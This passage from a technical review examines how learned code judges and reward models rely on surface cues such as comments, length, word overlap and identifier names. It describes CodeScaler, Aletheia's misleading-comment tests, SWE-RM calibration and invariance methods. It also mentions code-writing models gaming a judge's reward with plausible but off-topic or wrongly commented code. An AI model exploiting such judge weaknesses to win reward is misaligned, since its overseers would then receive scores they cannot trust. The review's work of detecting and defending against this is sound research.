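and this is lowest at w = log(p / (1 − p)). When p is 50%, the best w is zero and the model ignores comments. When p is 60%, the best w is 0.41, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.673. That is a small gain, but training will take it. A model that could trace every program would have no use for the comments, because behaviour alone would separate every pair. Tracing is hard to learn, though, and counting comments is easy, so a real model may well fall back on the comments wherever it can't follow the code.

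Training on pairs of candidates for the same problem rules out one kind of shortcut. Subtracting one score from the other cancels out whatever the two candidates share, so it doesn't help a model to give higher scores when a problem looks easy. This can help in yes/no training, because most attempts at easy problems pass.

A drawback is that the scores have no fixed zero. Adding 100 to all of them leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine a score above which to accept code. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), which trains judges for several qualities of code, adds a penalty that keeps the two scores in a pair summing to roughly zero. It also adds a term that trains the model to predict the text of the better candidate. Removing both additions lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on functional correctness from 91.75% to 89.43%.

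### Negatives that are off topic

Zhu and colleagues added an extra kind of negative example, a solution written for a different problem, to about 30% of CodeScaler's training data. They wanted to stop a code-writing model from earning a high reward with good-looking code unrelated to the question.

They trained versions of the judge with and without these examples and tested both on a mixture of ordinary and off-topic code. With the examples, the average score of off-topic code fell from −6.87 to −14.85, and AUC rose from 0.911 to 0.990. Correct code scored about 8.5 in both versions. The judge therefore learned to reject off-topic code, as intended.

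Off-topic training examples may also teach a shortcut, though this is an inference. A judge can reject a sorting program submitted for a graph problem by comparing vocabulary, without checking whether the program works. If it relies on the same comparison for on-topic code, it might be too generous to incorrect programs that use the right words. An AUC computed on a mixture that includes off-topic code can't show whether this happens, because it also rises when the judge gets better at rejecting the off-topic programs.

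### Candidates whose style reveals their source

If some of the models that write the candidates are better than others, a judge can do fairly well by recognising which model wrote the code. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, Gemma-3 4B's single attempts at the test problems passed 41.9% of the time and Phi-4 mini's passed 20.0%. The same five models wrote the training and test candidates, so a judge that had only learned to tell Gemma's style from Phi's would still beat guessing.

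No experiment in the study isolates this effect, but the selection results show that it can't fully explain the judges' performance. In those tests, the judges chose among up to ten candidates from a single small model, so recognising the author couldn't help them. In four of five cases, the chosen program passed more often than a single attempt by a much larger model from the same family. Random picking would not have achieved that, since the small models' single attempts were all clearly worse than the large models'.

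CodeScaler avoids the problem more directly, because the same model wrote both candidates in each ordinary pair. This should stop the judge from learning to prefer one author, although Zhu and colleagues did not compare it with a version trained on a mixture of authors. They did test the judge on code from other model families. On CodeContests problems, using it to pick the best of eight attempts raised the pass rate of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B from 18.41% to 25.10%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 15.90% to 21.76%.

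Shum and colleagues trained verifiers on attempts by Qwen3-Coder, by Claude Sonnet 4, or by both, and tested them on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash. Training on the mixture worked best, with an AUC of 0.804, compared with 0.785 for Qwen3-Coder's attempts alone and 0.778 for Claude's alone. All the test attempts came from one model, so recognising the source can't explain the higher score. A verifier trained on the mixture might still have learned to judge attempts by their source, but this would show only when it compared attempts by different models.

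### Length and completeness

The best evidence for a length bias comes from CodeScaler's errors. Zhu and colleagues examined groups of attempts at the same problem and found 347 groups in which the highest-scored attempt failed its tests and 166 in which the lowest-scored attempt passed. The highest-scored attempts that failed had 28% more code and 37% more algorithmic keywords than those that passed. Among the lowest-scored attempts, correct responses were about half as long as incorrect ones.

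In one example, the task is to count the swaps of neighbouring balls needed to move all the black ones to the right. A correct solution of 278 characters scored 3.9, while an incorrect one of 661 characters, which moves the black balls to the left, scored 7.5. The longer program also has a comment on almost every step and the shorter one has none, so it isn't clear whether length or comments raised the score.

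Zhu and colleagues conclude that their judge partly uses length and keywords as signs of quality. That is plausible, but problem difficulty could also explain the averages. Hard problems require longer programs and produce more failures, so the highest-scored failures would tend to be long even if the judge ignored length. Likewise, the lowest-scored attempts are more likely to be correct on easy problems, where programs tend to be short. A cleaner test would be to lengthen a program without changing what it does and check whether its score rises.

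It is also unclear where such a bias would come from. Longer code may have passed more often in the training pairs, or CodeScaler may have inherited a bias toward long, thorough answers from Skywork-Reward-V2, the general-purpose reward model that Zhu and colleagues started with.

Whether a software agent's log is complete is probably a strong cue to whether the attempt succeeded. An agent that runs out of time leaves a log that stops midway, and such an attempt has usually failed. It is sensible for a verifier to use this cue, but it helps little with finished attempts, where the verifier has to judge the patch.

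### Wrong labels

Random errors in the labels mostly make training less efficient, but consistent errors teach the judge something false. If weak tests keep missing the same kind of bug, a judge trained on the resulting labels will learn to accept that kind of bug.

Zhu and colleagues have some evidence that label quality matters. They trained a second CodeScaler on looser labels, which counted a candidate as correct if it passed more than 70% of its tests. Picking the best of eight attempts with this version gave an average pass rate of 42.41%, compared with 42.88% for the version trained on strict labels. When the two judges supplied the reward for training a code-writing model, the averages were 37.94% with the looser labels and 38.56% with the strict ones. Neither gap is large. The second comes mostly from one benchmark of simple problems, and the looser labels gave better results on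 two of the three contest benchmarks.

The difference was larger for a judge trained on KodCode, a dataset whose tests were written by a model. A code-writing model rewarded by that judge solved 11.58% of a set of Codeforces contest problems, compared with 15.95% for one rewarded by the standard CodeScaler. But KodCode has different problems as well as weaker tests, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. These experiments measure how useful the judge is. They don't test whether wrong labels make it rely on surface cues, so that remains an inference.

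### The balance of correct and incorrect examples

A judge trained on yes/no answers also learns how often the answer is yes. About 70% of the candidates in the study by Crupi and colleagues were incorrect. Before training, Llama-3.2 3B accepted 48% of incorrect code and Gemma-3 4B accepted 78%. Training cut these rates to 8% and 15%, but all four small judges rejected more correct code than before.

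Agreement with the tests, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.35 to 0.57 for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B. That is slightly above the 0.54 of GPT-4.1-mini, a much larger commercial model from 2025 that had no training for the task. Even Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B, which had given the same verdict on everything, reached 0.45. Rejecting more code at random would not have improved agreement, so the judges did more than become stricter.

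Crupi and colleagues also trained the judges to state what happened when the code ran, for instance which line crashed. In principle, this should make the verdict depend more on the code's behaviour and less on surface cues. The training did not significantly improve accuracy, and they did not test whether it changed what the judges relied on.

For SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of correct to incorrect attempts in the training data. Calibration error on Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts rose from 0.121 with two correct attempts for every incorrect one to 0.541 with one correct attempt for every eight incorrect ones, although AUC fell only from 0.755 to 0.738. This may be partly because Qwen3-Coder-Max solves about two thirds of the problems, close to the share of correct attempts in the two-to-one mixture. But that mixture also gave the best calibration for Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which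 solves only about half, so a matching share can't be the full explanation.

More training data also reduced calibration error, which was 0.481 for a verifier trained on 500 examples, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. Results from Shum and colleagues also suggest that best-of-N selection alone is not enough to evaluate a verifier. Two of their early verifiers improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but their AUCs differed by 0.095. When each supplied the reward for training an agent, one led to steady improvement and the other to collapse.

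AUC and calibration, like average accuracy, can't expose a shortcut that works on the test data. If tidy patches are correct 80% of the time, a verifier that scores every tidy patch 0.8 is well calibrated on those patches.

### A parser in front of the judge

Zhu and colleagues worried that a judge might give high scores to plausible code with broken syntax, much as the judge in Fetanat's experiment tolerated surplus brackets. When CodeScaler supplies the reward for training, a filter first checks that the response contains a single block of code and that Python can parse it. A response that fails either check gets a reward of zero. Otherwise, the reward is ln(1 + e^r), where r is CodeScaler's score. This value is always positive, so a response that passes the filter always gets a higher reward than one that fails.

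With both the filter and the formula added to the original Skywork model, the code-writing model trained with it solved 27.45% of CodeContests problems, up from 23.22%, and gained about two points on three other benchmarks. The filter only removes one kind of mistake that the judge could otherwise reward, and neither addition makes the judge better at reading code.

### Aletheia and the choice of training method

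The experiments described so far vary the data, but *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) keeps the data fixed and varies how the judge learns. Each judge sees a contest problem with two to five candidate solutions and must pick the only correct one. Random guessing would succeed about 32% of the time. The judges are versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a 2025 family of open reasoning models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

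The full method is reinforcement learning. The judge writes 16 answers to each question, each with a long chain of reasoning, and earns 1 point for naming the right candidate and 0 otherwise. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Venkatkrishna and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time:

- Without thinking traces, the judge writes an ordinary step-by-step analysis instead of long reasoning.
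- Without negative samples, it learns only from its right verdicts. The lists still contain incorrect code.
- Without on-policy training, it learns from a fixed set of answers collected beforehand instead of from its own latest ones.

All the training lists came from four fairly weak code models, and the incorrect programs in them passed at most half of their tests. Besides new lists of the same kind, the judges faced three changes: code from stronger models, incorrect programs that passed 70% to 90% of their tests, and lists with misleading comments. In the last of these, comments presented incorrect programs as, for example, the official solution, and described the correct program as faulty or as the work of a junior developer. The largest judges got these shares right:

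| Training of the 14B judge | Same kind as training | Stronger code models | Near misses | Misleading comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, long reasoning | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% | 83.7% |
| Fixed set of answers | 82.6% | 74.4% | 67.6% | 71.1% |
| Right verdicts only | 75.6% | 66.0% | 65.2% | 62.0% |
| Full method, reasoning capped at 4,096 tokens | 73.2% | 65.0% | 54.6% | 58.1% |
| Ordinary analysis, same cap | 63.5% | 55.1% | 44.2% | 54.2% |

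The comments don't change what any program does, so this column is the most direct evidence about surface cues. Adding them lowers the score by about 4 points with the full method, 12 with a fixed set of answers, and 14 with right verdicts only. How the judge is trained affects how easily comments mislead it, even when the training problems are the same.

Thinking traces alone don't give this protection. With reasoning capped at 4,096 tokens, the comments lowered the thinking version's score by 15 points and the ordinary analysis's by 9. Among the 7B judges, the ordinary analysis scored 52.2% on the misleading lists and the thinking version scored 44.0%. The thinking judges became both accurate and fairly hard to mislead only with a cap of 16,384 tokens.

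The relative importance of the ingredients also depended on the judge's size. Training on a fixed set of answers lowered the 1.5B judge's score by 23 points on average and the 14B judge's by about 7. Leaving out wrong verdicts lowered scores by 12 or 13 points at every size.

The other columns are weaker evidence about shortcuts. Near misses are harder to judge, so the drop of 21 points can be explained without a shortcut. The stronger code models were larger models from the same four families that wrote the training code, so a judge that had learned to recognise a family's style might still have relied on it. The test with comments didn't cover names either, because Venkatkrishna and colleagues chose the six changes that had most misled untrained models, and renaming identifiers was not among them.

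The misleading comments were also new to the judges, so the judges' reliance on them probably came from the models' earlier training, and the different methods removed different amounts of it. Adding randomly placed misleading comments to the training data, along with harder and unfamiliar code, improved the 1.5B judges only slightly.

Paul and colleagues later tested CodeScaler on Aletheia's misleading comments, using pairs of programs, where guessing scores 50%. The 8B version chose the correct program 72% to 75% of the time, depending on the programming language, while the Skywork model it was trained from scored about 57%. On a wider collection of correct and buggy code without such comments, the two scored almost the same, at 87.4% and 87.3%. Training on pairs of correct and incorrect programs seems to have made the judge harder to mislead, not just better at judging in general. However,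 the wider collection is mostly human-written code, which CodeScaler had not trained on.

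## Tests that reveal reliance on surface cues

Aletheia's misleading comments are one of several ways researchers can separate a program's appearance from its behaviour. Each method leaves open some explanation other than a shortcut, so a convincing case for a shortcut usually requires more than one method.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Let J(s, c) be 1 if a judge accepts candidate c for specification s, and 0 if it rejects it. A judge that goes by behaviour should meet two requirements:

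- **Invariance:** if a behaviour-preserving edit turns c into c′, then J(s, c′) = J(s, c).
- **Sensitivity:** if c is correct and a behaviour-changing edit turns it into an incorrect program c*, then J(s, c) = 1 and J(s, c*) = 0.

Each requirement has a rate:

invariance rate = verdicts that stay the same / behaviour-preserving edits

sensitivity rate = acceptances that become rejections / behaviour-changing edits of accepted, correct code

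The sensitivity rate leaves out correct programs that the judge had already rejected, because a second rejection wouldn't show whether it noticed the bug.

Neither rate means much alone. A judge that accepts everything has an invariance rate of 100% and a sensitivity rate of 0%. If a judge rejects a share q of all edited programs regardless of what the edit did, its invariance rate on code it accepted before the edit is 1 − q and its sensitivity rate is q, so the two add up to 100%. In the follow-up to the CoderEval study, GPT-4-turbo's two rates for Python add up to 161%, well above that total.

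A sum above 100% doesn't prove that a judge traces the code. Tool-inserted bugs may look different from harmless rewrites, for example by containing an odd operator, and the judge could be reacting to that. Invariance doesn't guarantee correct verdicts, since a judge can reject a correct program under every choice of names.

Researchers can also edit the specification and leave the candidate code unchanged. *Success is in the Details* (2025) used language models to reword programming problems slightly so that they need a different solution, for instance by replacing "swapping any two characters" with "swapping two adjacent characters". Human annotators checked the new versions. The study tested models that write code, but the same problems would also suit tests of judges. A correct solution to the original problem should usually fail the reworded one, even though the code is the same and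 its overlap with the specification has barely changed.

### Controlled edits

To measure these rates, researchers start with candidates known to be correct or incorrect and change one property of each. They rerun the tests to confirm that the behaviour stayed the same or broke, as intended, and then ask the judge about both versions. If the judge returns a number, they report the average change in score instead of a rate. The most common changes are renaming identifiers, inserting small bugs, and adding or removing comments.

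The method is strong because it keeps everything else fixed. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tasks other than code. In that study, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored identical responses under prompts that differed only in a demographic detail, so any difference in score had to come from the prompt. The scores were higher under the white and male prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is a version of the reward model from which Zhu and colleagues trained CodeScaler.

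An edit to code rarely changes just one thing. Renaming `word_count` to `x7` lowers the overlap with the specification, shortens the code and makes it look less natural. If the verdict changes, any of these could be the reason. Adding a version with ordinary but unrelated names would help separate these causes, because it lowers the overlap without making the code look strange.

The labels of edited programs can also be wrong. A changed comparison may not affect the program's behavior, and a test suite may miss a bug that an edit introduced. The results apply only to the edits that researchers tried, so a judge that ignores renaming may still rely on comments.

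### Hiding or swapping the specification

A program is functionally correct if it meets its specification. A judge that separates correct from incorrect candidates just as well without the specification is probably not checking whether they meet it. To test this, researchers keep the candidates the same, delete the specification or replace it with one from another problem, and measure how much the judge's scores, rankings or selections change.

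Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran this test on four reward models that score step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. They measured changes in individual scores for one of them, the smallest Skywork model. Deleting the problem generally changed its scores little. Pairing solutions with the wrong problem changed the scores more, and replacing the numbers in the problem with random ones changed them most, especially on primary-school word problems.

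They also used all four models to pick the best of several solutions. The table gives each model's average share of correct picks across four sets of problems, using the largest number of attempts they tried for that model. Qwen2.5-Math 7B wrote the solutions for the Skywork models, and a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote them for the others.

| Reward model | Attempts | No selection | Full problem | Problem deleted | Wrong problem |
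|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B | 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 8B, scores the outcome | 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 8B, scores each step | 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

When the models weren't shown the problem, they kept between 71% and 93% of their improvement over no selection. The drop looks tiny for the Skywork models partly because selection had gained them only two or three points. With four attempts, the smaller Skywork model lost half of its gain. The Llama models lost two or three points, which is harder to call negligible.

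Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent and largely ignore whether it answers the question. The first claim seems right, but the second is too strong. A written solution usually contains the problem's important numbers and a description of the calculation, so a reader can often reconstruct the problem from it. An arithmetic mistake is also a legitimate reason to reject a solution, and a reader can find one without seeing the problem.

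The tests that paired solutions with the wrong problem show that the models do use the problem when they have it. Every solution in these tests is wrong for the problem shown, so a perfect judge would score them all low and in effect pick at random. Three of the four models came close to this, doing about as well as no selection or slightly worse.

No one seems to have published this test for judges of ordinary programs. The closest equivalent is in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), where a verifier judges whether an English problem has been faithfully translated into logical formulas. Z3, a program that can solve such formulas, provided the labels by checking whether each translation was logically equivalent to a reference translation. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and then trained it further on hard negatives, which they created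 by making small changes to reference translations, such as reversing a comparison. Z3 discarded any change that left the meaning the same, whereas tests of ordinary code can't guarantee that all such changes are caught.

They scored 950 translations with different parts of the input missing or replaced. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance:

| What the verifier sees | With hard negatives | Without hard negatives |
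|---|---|---|
| Problem and its translation | 0.960 | 0.932 |
| Translation only | 0.781 | 0.859 |
| Problem only | 0.521 | 0.751 |
| Translation with another problem | 0.532 | 0.557 |

The final verifier scores well above chance when it sees only the translation, so some unfaithful translations can be detected without the problem text. Singh and colleagues note that this could be due to the translations' logic or their style. Randomizing the symbol names and shuffling the order of the formulas would help distinguish the two, but they did not try it. The earlier version relied less on the problem text when judging a translation. It also scored 0.751 without seeing any translation, because some problems tend to produce worse translations than others.

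Singh and colleagues rely mainly on the finding that giving the final verifier the wrong problem hurts its performance far more than giving it no problem. This shows that the verifier compares the problem with the code, but not that it compares them well, because a verifier that only looked for shared words would also fail when given an unrelated problem. The same objection applies to any swap between unrelated specifications. Swapping specifications that differ in one requirement, like those in *Success is in the Details*, would be a much better test.

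Deleting the specification may also fail to hide it, because a judge that has seen a famous programming problem many times can recognise it from the function's name. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found a related problem in judges of question answering, including GPT-4o. When the study replaced the reference answer with a different one, the judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference, apparently because they relied on what they already knew.

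Prompted judges may depend on the missing text more than Xu's reward models did. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied only the information given to three judges on seven benchmarks of generated text. That information mattered more than the choice of judge, although the judges' prices differed at least tenfold. In some tests, a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that lacked the material the answers had to be consistent with, and the revised answers were worse than the originals.

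### A worked example with 100 candidates

The remaining tests mostly use unedited candidates. A made-up dataset of 100 candidates, half of them correct, shows how the tests differ. Most of the correct candidates share many words with the specification, and most of the incorrect ones share few.

One judge accepts a candidate whenever the overlap is high and ignores everything else. Another has some ability to read code but leans on overlap when it is unsure. The table gives the number of right verdicts in each group:

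| Group | Candidates | Overlap-only rule | Partly reliant judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, high overlap | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| Correct, low overlap | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Incorrect, high overlap | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Incorrect, low overlap | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| Accuracy on this dataset | | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy with equal groups | | 50% | 74% |

The overlap-only rule scores 80% without analyzing what the code does. Its balanced accuracy is also 80%, because it accepts 40 of the 50 correct candidates and rejects 40 of the 50 incorrect ones. Balanced accuracy corrects for the share of correct candidates, but that doesn't expose the rule's reliance on overlap here.

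**A baseline that sees only the cue.** The 80% shows how little the other judge's 85% proves. With real data, researchers would compute the overlap, length or number of comments for each candidate, train a simple classifier on those figures alone, and test it on new problems. Researchers did this for language inference with the classifier that saw only the hypothesis. For code, the closest of the evaluations described above is the comparison with BLEU, but BLEU measures overlap with a reference solution, not with the specification.

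If a baseline classifier that uses only surface cues scores well on a dataset, a judge could score well there the same way. This doesn't show that a particular judge relies on those cues, because the baseline score is the same whichever judge is tested. A low baseline score doesn't prove that the dataset is free of shortcuts either, because the classifier may have missed a cue that a judge could use.

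**Sets that cross the cue with correctness.** Researchers choose the candidates so that all four groups are the same size, or give each group equal weight when they calculate accuracy. In the example, they could keep 10 candidates from each group. The overlap-only rule then gets 20 of 40 right, and the partly reliant judge drops to about 74%. A judge that was right 85% of the time in every group would stay at 85%. McCoy and colleagues built their language-inference test on the same principle.

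Researchers should also report results for each group separately. The partly reliant judge accepts half of the incorrect candidates with high overlap but only a tenth of those with low overlap, and an average would hide this difference.

A drop in accuracy on the balanced set does not prove that a judge relies on a shortcut. Correct programs with low overlap may use unusual methods, which makes them harder to follow, and incorrect programs with high overlap may be nearly correct. Either would lower the accuracy of even a judge that does not use overlap. Balancing one cue also leaves others, such as length, unbalanced.

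**Regression with correctness held fixed.** This method uses all the candidates as they are and estimates how much a cue affects the verdict among candidates with the same label. A simple version is

log(P(accept) / P(reject)) = α + β · correct + γ · overlap

where "correct" and "overlap" are 1 or 0 for each candidate. If the verdict depends only on correctness, γ is zero. For the partly reliant judge it is clearly positive, since high overlap raises the acceptance rate from 60% to 95% among correct candidates and from 10% to 50% among incorrect ones. Researchers can add terms for length, comments or the share of tests that a candidate fails, and so compare several cues at once. The analysis of CodeScaler's errors, in which the highest-scored failures were unusually long, lacks a step of this kind.

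The result is still a correlation, and it doesn't account for properties that nobody measured, such as how well hidden a bug is. Wrong labels can also distort it. If weak tests label some incorrect programs as correct, and these programs tend to have low overlap, a judge that rightly rejects them will seem to be penalising low overlap.

An important control is to compare programs written for the same problem. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, to judge their own programs, then used the models' answer probabilities and internal states to predict which programs would pass their tests. On a programming language not used to fit the predictors, the AUC was 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 between programs for the same problem. Much of the predictors'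 apparent skill came from recognising problems that the model tends to fail.

The wording of the task can also affect scores. *Poolwise* (2026) tested 17 general-purpose reward models and found that responses to longer prompts got lower scores on average, although people rated the responses about equally helpful. The drop was clear for 15 of the models. Comparing candidates only with others for the same specification removes both effects.

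### Automated search for cues

All of these methods test a cue that somebody has already thought of. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for new ones and added a check on whether a model uses them. They built the system for text classifiers, and it works in four steps:

1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for instance whether the second sentence contains "never".
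2. The system runs every pattern on the data and keeps those that go with a particular label. The link has to hold on one part of the data and again on another.
3. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong. If the classifier still predicts that label unusually often, the pattern goes on to the last step.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. The line of code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label clearly falls on average, the system counts the pattern as a cue that the classifier uses.

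On MNLI, a large set of language-inference examples, the search found ten patterns, including the known cues of word overlap and negation. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, used six. Neither model depended on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though the odds of its associated label were ten times as high when the pattern was present. So even a very strong correlation in the data doesn't show that a model relies on it.

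The search also found patterns in two sets of film reviews, mostly words that express praise or criticism. The last step rejected all 13 patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words are part of what the task measures. The edits are also a fairly weak test here, because a rewrite that has to stay positive without the word "wonderful" will probably use another word of praise.

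The method can find only patterns that a line of code can detect, which excludes vague properties such as a confident style. Removing a pattern can change other things in the text, and the system often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper bound for each one. When the researchers checked 100 accepted rewrites by hand, 94 had kept their original label.

Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a code judge. Their closest experiment used RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected responses for testing reward models. In one part of it, length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected response. In another, none of 95 proposed patterns survived. They ran only the first two steps of their method on this dataset and did not check any reward model, so these results describe only the data.

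The approach could suit code well. A single line of code can detect many surface cues, such as a comment on every loop or a function name taken from the specification. Running the tests on the rewritten program would also be a more reliable way to check whether its meaning has changed than asking a second model.

### Confidence and explanations

The 100 candidates also show how a well-calibrated judge can rely on a shortcut. Suppose the overlap-only rule scores high-overlap candidates 0.8 and low-overlap candidates 0.2. Of the 50 high-overlap candidates, 40 are correct, and of the 50 low-overlap candidates, 10 are. Both scores match the share of correct candidates, so the calibration error is zero. If the four combinations of high or low overlap and correct or incorrect code are equally common, half of the candidates at each score are correct, and the error rises to 0.3.

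Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, report that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned five models of BERT's generation on eight text-classification tasks. They counted a prediction as a shortcut if any of the three words that influenced it most was strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. On a grammar task, 67% of BERT's predictions counted as shortcuts, compared with 54% for DeBERTa, a later model. BERT's calibration error on that task was half of DeBERTa's (0.11 compared with 0.22).

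The pattern isn't consistent, though. On a task that sorts questions by type, BERT had both the highest share of shortcuts and by far the worst calibration. The definition of a shortcut is also very broad. It counts "awesome" as a shortcut in a positive review, even though the word is good evidence of a positive opinion. The study supports the claim that low calibration error doesn't rule out shortcuts, but not the stronger claim that the two go together.

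A code judge's confidence can be a poor guide even to whether a single verdict is right. Campos and colleagues tested whether models gave their yes-or-no verdicts a higher probability when those verdicts were correct. On contest problems, the AUC was at most 0.67 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 0.54 to 0.57, close to chance, for gpt-oss-20b. Both models answered without written reasoning, which lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy somewhat.

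A judge's explanation may not reveal the cues that influenced its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026) gave six judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, texts with invented labels. For example, some labels attributed a text to an expert or a language model, and others marked it as new or old. The study counted how often a label changed the verdict and how often the judge's explanation mentioned it. The judges favoured texts labelled as recent or as written by experts. Typically, none or almost none of the explanations mentioned a label that had a strong effect.

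Marioriyad and colleagues tested judges on creative writing and answers to factual questions, not on code. Judges might behave differently with code, where an explanation can point to a particular line. Most of the six models were also at least a year old when the study appeared. But the result shows that an explanation that doesn't mention a cue is weak evidence that the judge ignored it.

A judge's explanation is more useful as evidence when it contains a false claim. *Solver to System* (2026) asked models to find faults in scientific code and then examined their reasons, because scoring only the verdicts gives full credit to a lucky guess. An expert reviewed 20 cases in which a model had correctly called a damaged program invalid. Ten of these cases came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in four of those ten the expert found false claims about the code in the model's explanation. The sample is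 small, but it shows that a judge can reach the right verdict and justify it with false claims about the program.

Researchers can also look inside the model. Campos and colleagues took a small part of the model's internal state while it judged one program and copied it into the model while it judged another. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, this produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, so that part of the state can control the answer. But when the researchers used it to tell right verdicts from wrong ones in a new programming language, it did no better than a randomly chosen part of the same size. The experiment also did not test which features of a program produce that state, so it doesn't show whether the verdict came from the code's behaviour or from its names and comments.

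## Word overlap and identifier names

Critics who say that a judge relies on the words in the code can mean three different things. Suppose a specification asks for the average of the positive numbers in a list, and a reference solution, known to be correct, stores those numbers in a variable called `kept`. A candidate that also uses the name `kept` overlaps with the reference solution, while one that uses `positive_numbers` overlaps with the specification. The name `above_zero` shares no words with either text, but a reader can still guess from it what the variable holds.

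A code judge usually has no reference solution, so it can't reward code for resembling one, except perhaps when it has memorised a published solution. It can use word overlap with the specification and the meaning of identifier names, but the two are hard to separate because a good name often repeats a word from the specification. The most thorough measurements are of overlap with a reference, the kind of overlap that matters least for code judges.

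### Overlap between candidate and reference

Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, tested four metrics that score candidate code against a reference. CodeBLEU and CrystalBLEU are matching formulas. CodeBLEU adds comparisons of syntax and data flow to BLEU's token matching, and CrystalBLEU ignores short runs of tokens that appear in almost any program. CodeBERTScore and CodeScore are learned metrics.

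To measure how alike two programs look, Dristi and Dwyer average two quantities:

surface similarity = ½ (text similarity + tree similarity)

Two programs have high text similarity when few insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one into the other. Tree similarity compares the programs' syntax trees, which represent their grammatical structure.

Dristi and Dwyer give the example of a function that checks whether a string is a palindrome. It compares each character with its counterpart at the other end and returns `False` at the first mismatch. Changing `!=` to `==` leaves the surface similarity at 0.99, but the function now rejects every palindrome except the empty string. A one-line version that compares the string with its reverse has a surface similarity of only 0.48 but always gives the same answer as the original. Dristi and Dwyer put the functional similarity of the broken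 version at 0.00, which is too low if taken literally, because the original and the broken version both return `False` for "abc". The broken version does so because the middle letter matches itself.

LoCaL (short for "Looks Can Lie") is a set of 3,117 pairs of Python programs, each containing a reference solution and a variant of it. In 2,652 pairs, a tool made the variant by inserting a small bug into the reference. In the other 465, the variant is a faster version of the same program, usually written by GPT-4. The average surface similarity to the reference is 0.92 for the buggy variants and 0.64 for the faster versions.

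The labels come from differential fuzzing. GPT-4 drafted rules for valid inputs, such as that a list must be sorted and that a second argument must equal the list's length. Dristi and Dwyer checked these rules by hand. A fuzzer then generated 2,000 inputs for each function, or 1,000 for each complete program, and ran both versions on them. The label is the share of inputs on which the outputs match, averaged over five runs. CodeScore's test data had just over 100 tests per pair.

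By this measure, the faster versions match their references on 98.5% of inputs, and the buggy ones on 9.3%. Most of the bugs are therefore so drastic that almost any test suite would catch them. Random inputs could still miss a bug that appears only in rare cases, but few of these pairs seem to have one.

To isolate the effect of appearance, Dristi and Dwyer took 1,000 pairs of programs that do the same thing, one slow and one fast. An ideal metric would give every pair the same score, however different the two programs look. The first column below gives Spearman's correlation between each metric's scores and surface similarity. This correlation is 1 when the two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The other columns give the average distance between the metric's score and the label, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

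| Metric | Correlation with surface similarity | Error on CodeScore's test data | Error on LoCaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| CodeScore | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

CodeBLEU correlates highly with the surface measure almost by definition, because both compare text and syntax trees. CodeBERTScore's correlation is more informative because the metric is meant to tolerate different ways of writing the same code, yet it follows the surface measure as closely as CodeBLEU does.

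The average error rises by 0.47, from 0.30 to 0.77. The size of this increase depends heavily on the make-up of LoCaL, where 85% of the pairs contain a bug. A metric that scored every pair 1 would have an error of about 0.77, the same as the average of these four, while one that scored every pair 0 would have an error of about 0.23 and beat all four. The increase shows that the metrics give high scores to broken copies, but we can infer little from its size about how they would do on an ordinary mixture of candidates.

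Another of their experiments avoids this problem because it reports the average scores for each kind of pair separately:

| Metric | Working rewrite | Solution to another problem | Broken copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

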